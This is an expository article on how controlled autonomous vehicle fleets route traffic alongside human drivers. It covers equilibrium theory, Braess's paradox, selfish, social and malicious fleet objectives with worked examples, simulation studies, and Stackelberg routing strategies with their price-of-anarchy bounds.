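# Autonomous vehicle fleets in mixed traffic: routing for everyone's benefit and routing for the fleet's own

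## Why individual route choices waste time, and what a controlled fleet changes

Fleet routing in mixed traffic is the problem of choosing routes for a group of autonomous vehicles that share the roads with human drivers. A single controller, typically software that the fleet's operator runs, assigns each autonomous vehicle a route. Human drivers each choose their own route, usually the one they expect to be fastest. The two groups affect each other because traffic slows as more vehicles use a road. If the controller moves vehicles from a motorway to a side road, traffic speeds up on the motorway and slows down on the side road, and some human drivers change their routes in response. A large fleet can therefore change traffic across a network, including on roads where none of its vehicles drive.

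The economist Arthur Pigou pointed out in 1920 that drivers can waste time collectively when each takes the fastest road. Later researchers worked out how much time drivers lose and under what conditions. A controller that assigns routes could recover some of that time. It could also choose routes to benefit its own vehicles, which may help or hurt everyone else.

### How travel time depends on traffic

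Models of route choice represent a road network as links, the stretches of road between junctions, and usually take the number of vehicles travelling between each origin and destination as fixed. Each link has a travel-time function t(x), which gives the time it takes to drive the link when x vehicles use it during the period under study, such as a rush hour. The most popular one comes from the US Bureau of Public Roads (BPR):

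t(x) = t₀ (1 + 0.15 (x/c)⁴)

Here t₀ is the travel time on the empty road and c is the road's capacity. At half capacity the trip takes about 1% longer than on an empty road, at capacity 15% longer, and at twice capacity 3.4 times as long. (The flow x can exceed capacity because it really measures how many vehicles try to use the road.)

Boyles, Lownes and Unnikrishnan (2025), in *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I*, warn that modellers commonly use the wrong capacity in this formula. The constants 0.15 and 4 are meant for "practical capacity", an obsolete measure that is about 80% of the flow a road can actually sustain. Using the true maximum with these constants underestimates congestion. For a road at its true capacity, it gives a delay of 15% instead of about 37%.

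The formula is crude in other ways too. It gives one travel time for the whole rush hour, although the first vehicles to arrive meet no queue. It also places the delay on the overloaded link itself, but real queues form upstream of a bottleneck and can block other roads. Dynamic models, which track congestion every few seconds, handle this better, but they need more data and may have no equilibrium or several, so the static approach remains in wide use. *Certified benefit intervals for network changes under user equilibrium* (2026) and *The Evolution of Eco-routing under Population Growth* (2026), a study of six US cities, both use the BPR formula. Much of the theory about fleets makes the same simplifications.

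### User equilibrium and system optimum

Wardrop, in *Some Theoretical Aspects* (1952), wanted to predict how traffic would divide among alternative routes after a road improvement. He compared two criteria. Under the first, all routes in use between two points take the same time, and no unused route would be faster. Under the second, the average journey time is as low as possible. Traffic engineers now call the first state the user equilibrium and the second the system optimum.

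Wardrop thought the first was likely in practice, since drivers would keep switching routes until none of them could save time by doing so. He considered the second the most efficient because it minimises the total vehicle-hours on the road. He knew that comfort and the state of the roads also influence drivers, but found these hard to allow for. Boyles and colleagues also note that when a closed road reopens, some drivers stay on the detour they had learned, apparently because switching back would save too little time to bother with. User equilibrium is a reasonable first approximation of how drivers choose routes, but probably no more than that.

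Pigou's example shows how much the two states can differ. One unit of traffic travels from A to B by either of two roads. The slow road takes 1 hour however many vehicles use it. The fast road takes x hours, where x is the fraction of the traffic on it.

At user equilibrium everyone takes the fast road, because whenever x is below 1, a driver on the slow road could save time by switching. Every trip then takes an hour, and total travel time is 1. For any split, the total is x·x + (1 − x)·1, or 1 − x + x², which is lowest at x = 1/2. At that split, half the drivers spend half an hour on the fast road, the other half spend an hour on the slow one, and the total is 3/4.

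This arrangement cuts total travel time by a quarter without lengthening anyone's trip, but it won't last if drivers choose their own routes. Morandi (2021) observes in *Bridging the user equilibrium and the system optimum in static traffic assignment* that drivers on the slow road take twice as long as the others, and that any of them could switch. Pigou's example is also unusual in that the drivers on the slow road lose nothing compared with the equilibrium. If traffic slowed that road too, and some drivers already used it at equilibrium, sending more vehicles there would leave its users worse off than before.

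### The cost a driver imposes on others

The waste comes from a cost that drivers cause and do not bear. Suppose one more vehicle joins a link that already carries x vehicles. It spends t(x) on the link itself, and it slows each of the others by about t′(x), the rate at which travel time rises with flow. Its marginal cost, the increase in everyone's total travel time, is therefore

t(x) + x·t′(x)

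The second term is the externality, the delay to other vehicles. Drivers looking for the fastest route compare only the first term.

On Pigou's fast road t′(x) is 1, so the marginal cost is 2x. At equilibrium, the last driver to join spends an hour on the road and adds a total of one hour to the other drivers' trips. On the slow road, that driver would also spend an hour but delay nobody. At x = 1/2 the marginal cost is 1 on both roads, so moving more drivers would not reduce total travel time. In general, all the routes in use between two points have equal travel times at user equilibrium and equal marginal costs at the system optimum. A program that finds the user equilibrium can therefore find the system optimum if t(x) is replaced with t(x) + x·t′(x).

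For a road that follows the BPR formula, the externality is 0.6·t₀(x/c)⁴, which is exactly four times the congestion delay that the driver suffers. Two routes with equal travel times can therefore delay other people by different amounts. Suppose one 30-minute route is a long country road with no traffic, where a driver delays nobody. Another 30-minute route has 20 minutes of driving and 10 minutes of congestion delay, so a driver who takes it adds a total of 40 minutes to other people's trips. Both routes take the driver the same time, so a driver in a hurry has no reason to prefer the country road.

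### How bad it can get

The price of anarchy, a term coined by the computer scientist Christos Papadimitriou, is total travel time at user equilibrium divided by total travel time at the system optimum. In Pigou's example it is 1 divided by 3/4, or 4/3. Roughgarden and Tardos (2001) proved in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* that no network has a higher ratio if its roads have linear travel times a + bx, where a and b are not negative.

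Boyles and colleagues give a short proof. Let x stand for the equilibrium flow on each link and y for the optimal flow, and freeze every link's travel time at its equilibrium value. At those times no driver has a faster route available, so sending the traffic along the optimal routes would take at least as long:

Σ t(x)·x ≤ Σ t(x)·y

The right-hand side equals the optimal total, Σ t(y)·y, plus the sum of (t(x) − t(y))·y over all links. With linear times, each term of that sum is b(x − y)y, which is largest when y is half of x. Its value is then bx²/4, which is at most a quarter of x·t(x), the time that traffic spends on the link at equilibrium. The equilibrium total is therefore at most the optimal total plus a quarter of the equilibrium total, which gives the 4/3 bound.

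More time can be wasted when travel time rises more steeply with flow. The bound is about 1.63 when travel time grows with the square of the flow and 1.90 for the cube, and the same pattern gives about 2.15 for the fourth power, which the BPR formula uses. If travel time approaches infinity as a road fills up, there is no bound. Roughgarden and Tardos proved that even then, user equilibrium never takes more total time than the best possible routing of twice as much traffic. These are worst cases, and in models of real cities the gap between user equilibrium and the best routing is typically a few percent.

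### Braess's paradox

When drivers choose their own routes, adding a road can even make everyone's trip slower. The mathematician Dietrich Braess described this in a 1968 paper, published in English as *On a Paradox of Traffic Planning* (Braess, Nagurney and Wakolbinger, 2005).

In the version that Boyles and colleagues use, six vehicles can take either of two routes. Each route has a narrow link, which takes 10x minutes when x vehicles are on it, and a wide link, which takes 50 + x minutes. Three vehicles take each route, so every trip lasts 30 + 53 = 83 minutes. Then a connecting link opens, with a travel time of 10 + x minutes, and creates a third route that uses both narrow links and neither wide one. The first driver to switch to it arrives in 81 minutes, which saves that driver 2 minutes but adds a net 28 minutes to the other five drivers' combined travel time. After a second driver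 switches, traffic settles with two vehicles on each of the three routes, and every trip takes 92 minutes.

All six would be better off if none of them used the new link, but each would gain by using it if the others did not.

### What a controlled fleet adds

In both examples the better outcome requires some drivers to stay on a route when a faster one is open to them. Drivers who choose for themselves won't do this, and navigation apps that find each user the fastest route don't change that. Morandi cites work suggesting that real-time navigation leaves traffic close to the usual inefficient equilibrium, because the devices don't account for the effect of many simultaneous choices. In principle, each driver could be charged a toll equal to the cost they impose on others, so that the best route for the driver, counting the toll, was also the best for traffic as a whole. Drivers could also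 be asked to take assigned routes, but they may well ignore a system that regularly gives them slower ones.

A fleet controller can send an autonomous vehicle along a slower route every day, and the vehicle will not switch to a faster one. Its passengers still lose the time, however, and may not accept that. A controller with thousands of vehicles also changes travel times by its own decisions and can plan for that, whereas a single driver has almost no effect on travel times and can treat them as given.

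When the controller takes vehicles off a crowded road, the road gets faster and human drivers switch to it from other routes, which may cancel some or all of the improvement. Any prediction about a fleet therefore depends on how the controller and the human drivers respond to each other. Researchers model this in two main ways.

In leader-follower routing, also called Stackelberg routing after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, the controller commits to its routes first, anticipating how the rest of the traffic will respond. *Duality Approach to Bilevel Programs with a Convex Lower Level* (2016) has a compact version. The leader controls a fraction α of the traffic, which is the fleet share, and chooses routes that minimize the average delay after the remaining traffic settles into an equilibrium around the leader's vehicles.

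*Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents* (2026) models routing as a simultaneous game, in which neither the fleet's controller nor the human drivers commit to routes first. The controller minimises everyone's total travel time, taking the human drivers' current routes as fixed. The human drivers look for their fastest routes, taking the fleet's routes as fixed. The game is in equilibrium when neither the controller nor any human driver can do better by changing only their own routes.

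The difference matters when human drivers are likely to react. Suppose a controller considers moving 200 vehicles off a crowded bridge. In the simultaneous game, it counts the time saved by everyone still on the bridge, assuming the human drivers all stay where they are. As a leader, it also counts the drivers who will switch to the bridge once it is faster, and the move may turn out to achieve nothing. At least when the human response is predictable, a leader never does worse by its own measure than it would in the simultaneous game, because it can always commit to the routes it would have ended up with in that game.

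Both models require a lot from the controller. *Detection of coordinated fleet vehicles in route choice urban games* (2025) points out that a controller needs to predict where human drivers will settle even to compute and apply the simultaneous equilibrium. The paper instead uses a "myopic" fleet, whose controller forecasts each day's human traffic from a model of driver behaviour and from what drivers did before, without assuming that traffic is in equilibrium. This is probably closer to what a real operator could manage.

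The controller could minimise the travel time of all vehicles or only that of its own fleet. The first objective requires it to count the whole externality of every vehicle it routes, but under the second it counts only the part that falls on other fleet vehicles. A very small fleet minimising only its own travel time should behave much like ordinary drivers, and one that made up all the traffic would aim for the system optimum, because there would be nobody else to delay. For fleets in between, which share the road with human drivers who keep rerouting, it is much harder to guess how either objective would change travel times, and for whom.

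## One fleet, five objectives

The same 100 vehicles on the same two roads can shorten other people's trips or lengthen them, depending on what their controller minimises. Researchers often write the objective as a weighted sum of two quantities: T_F, the total travel time of the fleet, and T_H, the total travel time of human drivers. The controller chooses routes that minimise

λ_F·T_F + λ_H·T_H

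With a positive weight λ the controller tries to shorten that group's travel time, with a weight of zero it ignores the group, and with a negative weight it tries to make the group's trips longer. Jamróz, Akman and colleagues (2025), in *Social implications of coexistence of CAVs and human drivers*, compared five combinations:

| Objective | λ_F | λ_H | What the controller tries to do |
|---|---|---|---|
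| Selfish | 1 | 0 | Shorten the fleet's total travel time |
| Altruistic | 0 | 1 | Shorten human drivers' total travel time |
| Social | 1 | 1 | Shorten everyone's total travel time |
| Malicious | 0 | −1 | Lengthen human drivers' total travel time |
| Disruptive | 1 | −9 | Lengthen human drivers' travel time at a limited cost to the fleet |

The selfish objective is the obvious one for a commercial operator, and the social one is what a city would want. An altruistic fleet is harder to imagine, but Jamróz and colleagues suggest vehicles carrying non-perishable goods, whose own travel time hardly matters. A malicious operator might hope to drive other traffic out of part of the network and control it later. A disruptive operator wants the same thing but has a budget. With a weight of −9, its controller would give up as much as nine minutes of fleet time to cost human drivers one minute. *Detection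 of coordinated fleet vehicles in route choice urban games* uses −1 instead, which makes the trade one for one. (Operators may also care more about winning customers than about travel times, as *Market share maximizing strategies of CAV fleet operators may cause chaos* (2025) assumes.)

To see how the weights turn into routes, take a road with travel time t that carries h human drivers and f fleet vehicles. One more fleet vehicle raises the controller's objective by

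λ_F·t + (λ_F·f + λ_H·h)·t′

This is the marginal cost, t + (f + h)·t′, with each group's time weighted separately. A selfish controller counts t + f·t′, which leaves out delays to human drivers. An altruistic controller counts only h·t′, which leaves out its own vehicles' travel time. A malicious controller counts −h·t′, which is lowest where an extra vehicle delays human drivers most.

Many papers use "altruistic" for the social objective. The altruistic vehicles in *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents* minimise everyone's total travel time, and those in *Network traffic management via exclusive roads for altruistic vehicles* try to bring traffic to the system optimum. In *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* (2024), altruistic agents take account of their own contribution to congestion. Vocabulary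 can change even within a research group. *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2024) shares all its authors with the study by Jamróz and colleagues, but it calls a vehicle altruistic if it minimises everyone's delay and social if it gives half the weight to its own delay and half to everyone's. Its "selfish" vehicle minimises only its own travel time, whereas a selfish fleet controller minimises the total for all its vehicles and may slow some of them to speed up the rest.

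In practice, a social controller slows its own vehicles only when other people gain more than the fleet loses, while a strictly altruistic one has no such limit.

### The same 100 vehicles under each objective

Suppose 1,000 drivers commute by one of two roads. Road A takes 10 + 0.01q minutes when q vehicles use it, and road B takes 15 + 0.01q. By habit, 650 drivers take A and 350 take B, so A takes 16.5 minutes, B takes 18.5 and the mean trip lasts 17.2. A fleet then replaces 10% of each group, 65 drivers on A and 35 on B. The remaining human drivers, 585 on A and 315 on B, keep to their usual roads.

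| Objective | Fleet vehicles on A and B | Mean fleet trip (min) | Mean human trip (min) | Total for all 1,000 (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fleet | – | – | 17.20 | 17,200 |
| Selfish | 100 and 0 | 16.85 | 17.31 | 17,259.5 |
| Social | 40 and 60 | 17.75 | 17.13 | 17,187.5 |
| Altruistic | 0 and 100 | 19.15 | 17.01 | 17,219.5 |
| Malicious | 100 and 0 | 16.85 | 17.31 | 17,259.5 |

The selfish controller sends every vehicle to A. Even with all 100 there, another fleet vehicle on A would add 16.85 minutes of its own travel time and 1 minute of delay to the rest of the fleet. That total of 17.85 minutes is less than the 18.15 minutes it would spend on B. Compared with the drivers they replaced, the fleet's passengers save 35 minutes in total. Human drivers lose 94.5 minutes in total. Those on A each lose 21 seconds, while those on B each gain 21 seconds because the fleet has left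 their road.

Total travel time is lowest with 625 vehicles on A. A already has 585 human drivers, so the social controller adds 40 fleet vehicles and sends the other 60 to B. The fleet's total travel time rises by 55 minutes and the human drivers' falls by 67.5. The net saving is 12.5 minutes, less than 0.1% of the total, because the drivers' habits had already put traffic close to the best split.

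An extra vehicle delays human drivers by a combined 5.85 minutes on A and 3.15 on B, so the altruistic controller sends all its vehicles to B. This saves human drivers 175.5 minutes but adds 195 minutes to the fleet's travel time, and traffic as a whole ends up slower than before the fleet arrived.

The malicious controller compares the same two delays and picks the larger, which also puts every vehicle on A. A disruptive controller does the same here, whether its weight is −9 or −1. An observer who saw only the routes could not tell whether the operator wanted to save its passengers time or delay everyone else.

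### What a small selfish fleet exploits

In this example 350 drivers take B even though A is two minutes faster. Standard models of route choice allow for this by giving each driver a personal term for each route, which covers taste, habit and mistaken beliefs about travel times. Drivers take the route with the lowest sum of expected travel time and personal term. If the personal terms follow a Gumbel distribution (roughly a bell curve with one heavier tail), the share of drivers who take A is

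P_A = exp(−T_A/β) / (exp(−T_A/β) + exp(−T_B/β))

where T_A and T_B are the expected travel times. This is the logit model. Modellers like it mainly because the formula is simple, and Jamróz and colleagues report similar results with normally distributed terms. The parameter β measures how much the personal terms vary. With β close to zero nearly everyone takes the faster road, and with a very large β drivers split almost evenly, whatever the travel times. A β of about 3.2 minutes produces the 650/350 split above. If β were half a minute, 98% of drivers would choose a road that was two minutes faster.

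Once traffic settles under this model, no driver believes that switching routes would help, although some misjudge travel times or care about something other than travel time. Researchers call this state a stochastic user equilibrium.

A small selfish fleet saves time by exploiting the difference in travel time between the two roads. If every driver minimised travel time, 750 would take A and both roads would take 17.5 minutes. Because some drivers stay on B out of habit, A is less crowded than that and the mean trip takes 17.2 minutes. A selfish controller fills some of the space they leave on A, which undoes part of the benefit they were unintentionally providing.

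This still works if human drivers react to the fleet. With β unchanged, about 20 of them move from A to B after the fleet arrives. The mean trip then takes 16.65 minutes for the fleet and 17.28 minutes for human drivers. The fleet does even better than when human drivers kept their routes, and human drivers are still worse off than before.

It stops working if human drivers always choose the faster road. Both roads then take 17.5 minutes, so the fleet has no faster road to move to. The fleet could save its passengers about two seconds each by shifting a dozen vehicles from A to B, but human drivers would soon move to A and equalise the travel times again.

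A much larger selfish fleet can gain even against perfect drivers, for a different reason. Suppose it has 600 of the 1,000 vehicles. They delay each other so much that the controller does best to keep 275 of them on B. The other 325 take A, along with all 400 human drivers, so no human drivers are left on B to switch to A and cancel the improvement. Trips take 17.25 minutes on A and 17.75 on B. The fleet averages 17.48 minutes, slightly better than the 17.5 everyone had before, and human drivers gain more than the fleet because none of them use B.

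In *Do People Use the Shortest Path?*, Zhu and Levinson (2015) measured how closely real drivers follow the fastest route. They used GPS devices to record volunteers' trips around Minneapolis and St Paul for 8 to 13 weeks, then compared each route with the fastest one available, based on travel times recorded by the same vehicles. About 34% of all trips followed the fastest route exactly, but only 13.5% of commutes did. Many of the non-commuting trips were short and had few real alternatives. About half of all trips took less than 30 seconds longer than the fastest route, and almost 90% took less than 5 minutes longer.

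This suggests that a selfish fleet would find something to exploit, but not much on most trips. Some of the difference may also not be error. Zhu and Levinson mention drivers who drop off a child or stop for coffee on the way, and a driver who takes B for such a reason loses nothing by it. Whatever the reason others take B, the drivers on A lose time when the fleet crowds their road.

### Simulations with drivers who learn

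The worked example moves human drivers by formula, but real drivers find out about traffic by driving in it. Jamróz and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers who choose each day between two routes across a river. Route A takes 5 minutes when empty and has a capacity of 500 vehicles. Route B takes 15 minutes and has a capacity of 800. Travel time rises with the square of the flow:

t = t₀ (1 + (q/Q)²)

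where Q is the capacity. At user equilibrium about 755 vehicles would take A and every trip would last 16.4 minutes. The best split has about 600 on A and a mean of 14.8 minutes.

Each simulated driver remembers an expected travel time for both routes. After a trip, the driver updates only the estimate for the route taken, giving the new travel time a weight of 20% and the old estimate 80%. To choose a route, the driver adds a fixed personal term to each estimate, drawn for each route from a Gumbel distribution with β = 5. The driver picks at random one time in ten and otherwise takes the route with the lower sum.

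The simulation runs for 200 days with human drivers only, and then a fleet replaces a chosen fraction of them. The system has 100 days to settle before Jamróz and colleagues compare days 301–400 with days 101–200. Fleet vehicles drive exactly like human drivers and differ only in how they get their routes. Each day, the controller has the number of human drivers who will take each route before it assigns routes to its own vehicles.

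When the fleet is a small share of traffic, the results match the worked example. A selfish controller sent every fleet vehicle along A, which shortened the fleet's trips and lengthened those of human drivers. Malicious and disruptive fleets had similar effects. A social controller sent every fleet vehicle along B. Both social and altruistic fleets made other people's trips shorter and their own longer.

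Above a share of around 25%, a selfish fleet's vehicles still did better than the drivers they had replaced, but the remaining human drivers now gained even more. The controller was keeping some of its own vehicles on B so that A kept moving, and it held back more of them as the fleet grew. When every vehicle belonged to the fleet, 60% took A, which is the system optimum. Passengers in a social fleet lost less time as the fleet grew, and at very large shares their trips became shorter than before. Trips in an altruistic fleet became extremely long.

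Jamróz and colleagues also measured how far the mean travel time was from the best possible (the "optimality gap") and how much travel times differed between drivers (the standard deviation, or "equity gap"). A large enough social fleet closed the optimality gap completely, but it did so by making trips less equal, since at the best split A takes about 12 minutes and B almost 19. Selfish fleets made traffic less efficient at small shares and more efficient at large ones. Large altruistic fleets shortened human drivers' trips but did badly on both measures, making traffic much worse overall.

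Large malicious and disruptive fleets often kept traffic from settling. When travel time rises ever more steeply with flow, each vehicle a malicious controller adds to a road does more harm than the last, so the controller does the most harm by putting the whole fleet on one road. *Detection of coordinated fleet vehicles in route choice urban games* describes the resulting cycle on two identical roads. The controller picks the road with more human drivers, who leave it over the next few days. Once the other road has more human drivers, the whole fleet switches to it, and the cycle repeats. Human drivers need days to learn, but the fleet can switch overnight, so it keeps congesting the road most of them are using. If the fleet kept to any fixed split between the roads, human drivers would adjust and suffer much less. In the simulations by Jamróz and colleagues, large malicious and disruptive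 fleets made trips longer for everyone, including their own passengers.

In the same two-road example, the outcome depends on whether the fleet and human drivers choose simultaneously or the fleet commits first. If the two groups are equal in number, the simultaneous game has no equilibrium with fixed routes, because human drivers go to whichever road the fleet doesn't take, and the fleet then has a reason to follow them. A malicious leader that has to commit to a strategy in advance does best by choosing one road for the whole fleet at random each day, which makes travel times vary widely.

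Two further experiments with selfish fleets varied driver behaviour and the amount of traffic. When drivers' personal terms varied more (a larger β), the fleet gained more, especially at small shares, and human drivers tended to lose slightly. When drivers stuck closely to the faster route, both groups gained and human drivers gained most, particularly at large shares. This fits the explanation above that small fleets gain from other people's detours, while large ones gain mostly from reducing the delays they cause themselves.

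Traffic ranged from 250 to 2,600 vehicles on two routes with a combined capacity of 1,300. In light traffic, route A is much faster, but some drivers still prefer B. The selfish fleet gained at human drivers' expense in these conditions, and more so as its share grew. In very heavy traffic, belonging to the fleet made almost no difference, because both routes were overloaded and the controller had nowhere better to send vehicles. For the levels in between, Jamróz and colleagues contradict themselves. In the text, the fleet travels faster than human drivers, but in a figure caption it travels slower and human drivers gain. The caption is probably right, because it agrees with their main experiment with 1,000 vehicles, in which human drivers gained most from large selfish fleets.

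Jamróz and colleagues argue that real cities would offer a fleet even more to exploit, since they have more routes, less regular traffic and more diverse drivers than the model. That may be so, but some of the model's assumptions make exploitation easier. With β = 5, 27% of drivers would choose a route that they expected to take five minutes longer. Only about a tenth of the trips that Zhu and Levinson recorded took more than five minutes longer than the fastest route. The comparison is loose, since many of those trips had no alternative that was so much slower, but it suggests that the simulated drivers are easier to exploit than real ones. The simulated drivers also have no navigation apps, and a few bad days can make them avoid a route for weeks. Jamróz and colleagues acknowledge that real drivers may have better information, and that a real controller would not know exactly how travel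 time depends on traffic.

### Can a controller predict human drivers?

The assumption most favourable to the fleet is that its controller knows each day's human traffic in advance. How much this matters depends on the objective. In the worked example, suppose the controller expects 585 human drivers on A but 610 turn up, with 290 on B. A selfish controller that still sends all 100 vehicles to A loses almost nothing, because the ideal number would have been 95. A social controller that still sends 40 to A ends up with 650 vehicles there, the same number as before there was a fleet, and the whole saving disappears. A small fleet can save its own passengers time by knowing only which road is faster, but to reach the system optimum it needs to know how far human drivers are from it.

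The forecast could be very simple. *Detection of coordinated fleet vehicles in route choice urban games* notes that a controller could use the previous day's counts where traffic changes little from day to day. In simple settings, a fleet that does this often settles into something like the equilibrium of the simultaneous game. The method is weakest when drivers are reacting to something new, such as the arrival of the fleet.

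A controller also only needs to know how many drivers will take each route, which seems easier to predict than what any particular driver will do. Yildirimoglu and Kahraman (2018), in *Searching for empirical evidence on traffic equilibrium*, examined the GPS traces of taxis carrying passengers in Shenzhen on one weekday. For each trip, they used the taxis' recorded travel times to work out the fastest route. Only 28% of the trips followed it exactly, or 38% allowing for a 10% difference. But the total traffic that these fastest routes would have sent through each junction matched the observed pattern fairly well, because many of the individual deviations cancelled out.

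This is encouraging for a fleet controller, but it does not test forecasting. Yildirimoglu and Kahraman already knew the day's travel times, which a controller would have to predict. Taxi drivers may also choose routes differently from commuters. A fairly good match across a city could hide errors of a few per cent on a particular bridge, and an error of that size was enough to cancel the social fleet's saving in the worked example.

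In simulation, a selfish fleet can benefit without perfect foresight. Akman and colleagues replaced a third of 1,200 simulated drivers in a small Hungarian town with vehicles that learned their routes by trial and error. These vehicles saw only which routes earlier vehicles had taken, but still cut their own travel times by up to 5%. *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* (Psarou, Rams and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar simulation of Ingolstadt, in which selfish learning vehicles with a 40% share made other people's trips 1.7% longer.

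## How a benevolent controller chooses routes

In leader-follower routing, a controller whose goal is to shorten everyone's trips evaluates each plan by the traffic that will result after human drivers react to it.

Let f be the number of fleet vehicles on a link and h the number of human drivers. The controller looks for the fleet routes that minimise

Σ (f + h)·t(f + h)

where the sum runs over all links and h is the user equilibrium that forms around the fleet. At that equilibrium no human driver has a faster route available, so for every other way y of routing the human drivers,

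Σ h·t(f + h) ≤ Σ y·t(f + h)

Mathematicians call the whole problem a bilevel program because, to evaluate any plan, the controller has to solve a second problem, which is predicting where human drivers will go.

In Pigou's example, where the slow road takes one hour and the fast road takes x hours, the second problem is trivial. Suppose the fleet share α is 0.2 and the controller sends an amount s of traffic down the slow road. The fast road never takes more than an hour, so every human driver uses it, and total travel time is (1 − s)² + s. This total falls until s reaches 1/2, which is more than the fleet's share, so the controller should send its whole fleet down the slow road. The total is then 0.84, compared with 1 without control and 0.75 at the system optimum.

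In most networks human drivers do change routes, and the controller gains from anticipating this. *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents* shows that in a simultaneous game, where nobody commits first, a central controller reaches the same equilibria as separate vehicles that each try to reduce everyone's total travel time. The proof assumes convex travel times, which rise at a constant or increasing rate with traffic. If a controlled fleet does better than separate well-meaning vehicles, it is because its controller commits to routes first and predicts how human drivers will respond.

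### Why the best plan is hard to find

Korilis, Lazar and Orda proposed this kind of control in 1997, for data networks rather than roads. They asked when a leader that routes part of the traffic can bring the whole network to its optimum. Sharon, Albert and colleagues write in *Traffic Optimization For a Mixture of Self-interested and Compliant Agents* (2017) that the 1997 method worked for any number of parallel links between one origin and one destination, but only with a very specific kind of travel-time function.

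Roughgarden's *Stackelberg Scheduling Strategies* (2004) set out the version of the problem that most later work uses. It describes tiny jobs that share machines, each of which slows down as its load grows. Each machine is mathematically the same as a road, so the results apply to traffic on parallel roads. Roughgarden showed that finding the leader's best plan is NP-hard even on parallel roads with linear travel times. No known method solves every large instance of an NP-hard problem in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. As Sharon and colleagues point out, parallel roads are a special case of a road network, so the general problem is at least as hard.

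Much of the difficulty is deciding which roads to fill so heavily that human drivers avoid them. With 30 parallel roads there are more than a billion possible combinations, and a combination that looks poor may become good after one more change. Even so, *Stackelberg Routing in Arbitrary Networks* (Bonifaci, Harks and Schäfer, 2010) describes a method by Kumar and Marathe that gets as close to the best plan as desired on parallel roads in a reasonable time. Sharon and colleagues also found an efficient method for fleets large enough to bring about the system optimum. For other cases, researchers have mostly studied simple rules that are easy to compute and examined how poor their results can be.

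### Two simple strategies

The two best-known rules start by computing the system optimum, as if the controller could route every vehicle. They differ in which part of the optimal traffic flow they assign to the fleet.

Under "largest latency first" (latency means travel time), the controller:

1. ranks the routes in the optimum by how long they take there, slowest first;
2. sends fleet vehicles down the slowest route until it carries its optimal flow;
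3. moves on to the next slowest, and continues until it has placed the whole fleet.

The controller sends its vehicles along the slow routes, because human drivers will fill the fast routes on their own but won't choose the slow ones.

Under SCALE, a fleet that makes up a fraction α of the traffic sends α times the optimal flow down every route. In Pigou's example the optimum has half the traffic on each road, so a fleet with a 20% share puts 0.1 on each. All the human drivers still take the fast road, which then carries 0.9 of the traffic and takes 0.9 hours. The total travel time is 0.9² + 0.1 = 0.91.

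| | Traffic on the slow road | Human trip (min) | Mean fleet trip (min) | Total travel time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0 | 60 | 60 | 1 |
| SCALE | 0.1 | 54 | 57 | 0.91 |
| Largest latency first | 0.2 | 48 | 60 | 0.84 |
| System optimum | 0.5 | – | – | 0.75 |

Largest latency first recovers 64% of drivers' wasted time, and SCALE recovers 36%. SCALE does worse because half its fleet drives on the fast road, where human drivers would have gone anyway. It achieves exactly what largest latency first would with half the fleet.

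Under largest latency first, the fleet's passengers travel for an hour and human drivers for 0.8 hours. The passengers are no worse off than before, because everyone used to take an hour and the slow road's travel time is fixed, but only the human drivers benefit.

SCALE is more practical than largest latency first in a network with many origins and destinations. Largest latency first, as Bonifaci and colleagues define it, lets the controller choose which trips it controls, so it might control every trip between two suburbs and none in the city centre. An operator that carries passengers can't do this, because the passengers decide where they want to go. SCALE only requires the fleet to have the same share of traffic between every origin and destination, which is still a strong assumption but a more plausible one.

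A controller can also use SCALE as a starting point. *Duality Approach to Bilevel Programs with a Convex Lower Level* reformulates the leader's problem so that standard numerical methods can improve a plan step by step. Starting from SCALE, its algorithm found significantly better plans.

### What the strategies guarantee

The usual measure is again the price of anarchy, now calculated after human drivers have reacted to the fleet. These are the main upper bounds that Bonifaci and colleagues prove or report. The bounds for "any" travel times assume that travel time never falls as traffic rises and that x·t(x) is convex.

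| Network | Travel times | Strategy | Upper bound | With α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel roads | Linear | Largest latency first | 4/(3 + α) | 1.25 |
| Parallel roads | Any | Largest latency first | 1/α | 5 |
| Any | Linear | SCALE | (1 + r)²/(1 + 2r), where r = √(1 − α) | 1.29 |
| Any | Fourth power, as in the BPR formula | SCALE | No simple formula | 1.98 |

Without control, the bound is 1.33 for linear travel times and 2.15 for fourth-power travel times, and there is no bound for arbitrary travel times. The 1/α bound is therefore remarkable in theory, because it means that even a small fleet rules out unlimited waste on parallel roads.

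Its proof is short if one adapts an argument that Bonifaci and colleagues use for general networks. Let L be the time that the fleet's fastest route takes at the optimum. The fleet has taken the slowest routes, so the roads that the optimum leaves to human drivers take at most L at their optimal flows. Human drivers can't have trips longer than L, because each of those roads would then carry more than its optimal flow, and there aren't enough human drivers for that. Fleet vehicles are no slower than they would be at the optimum.

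Let F be the fleet's total travel time at the optimum. Each fleet vehicle takes at least L there, so F is at least αL, and L is at most F/α. The total for everyone is therefore at most

F + (1 − α)·F/α = F/α

Since F is only part of the optimal total, the result is at most 1/α times the optimum.

The bound for linear travel times can't be improved either. Suppose Pigou's fast road takes 1.25x hours when a share x of the traffic uses it. Without a fleet, 80% of drivers use it, 20% use the slow road, and every trip takes an hour. If a fleet with a 20% share takes the slow road, the human drivers who used to be there move to the fast road. The fast road again carries 80% of the traffic and takes an hour, so nobody saves any time. The average trip would take 0.8 hours at the optimum, so the ratio is 1/0.8 = 1.25, which equals the bound.

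A fleet with a share of 20% or less cannot reduce total travel time on these roads, however its controller routes it. With a 30% share, the total falls to about 0.91. *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (Wang, He and Li, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a model of lane choice on a stretch of motorway where an on-ramp and an off-ramp are close together. As the fleet's share grew, total delay fell only at certain thresholds and stayed constant between them. A city that sees no benefit from a small cooperative fleet might therefore still benefit from a larger one.

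#### Networks that are not parallel roads

Guarantees similar to 1/α hold for some more complicated networks. Swamy proved a bound of 1 + 1/α for series-parallel networks with one origin and one destination, which are built by repeatedly joining roads end to end or side by side. The network in Braess's paradox is not series-parallel because a link crosses between its two routes.

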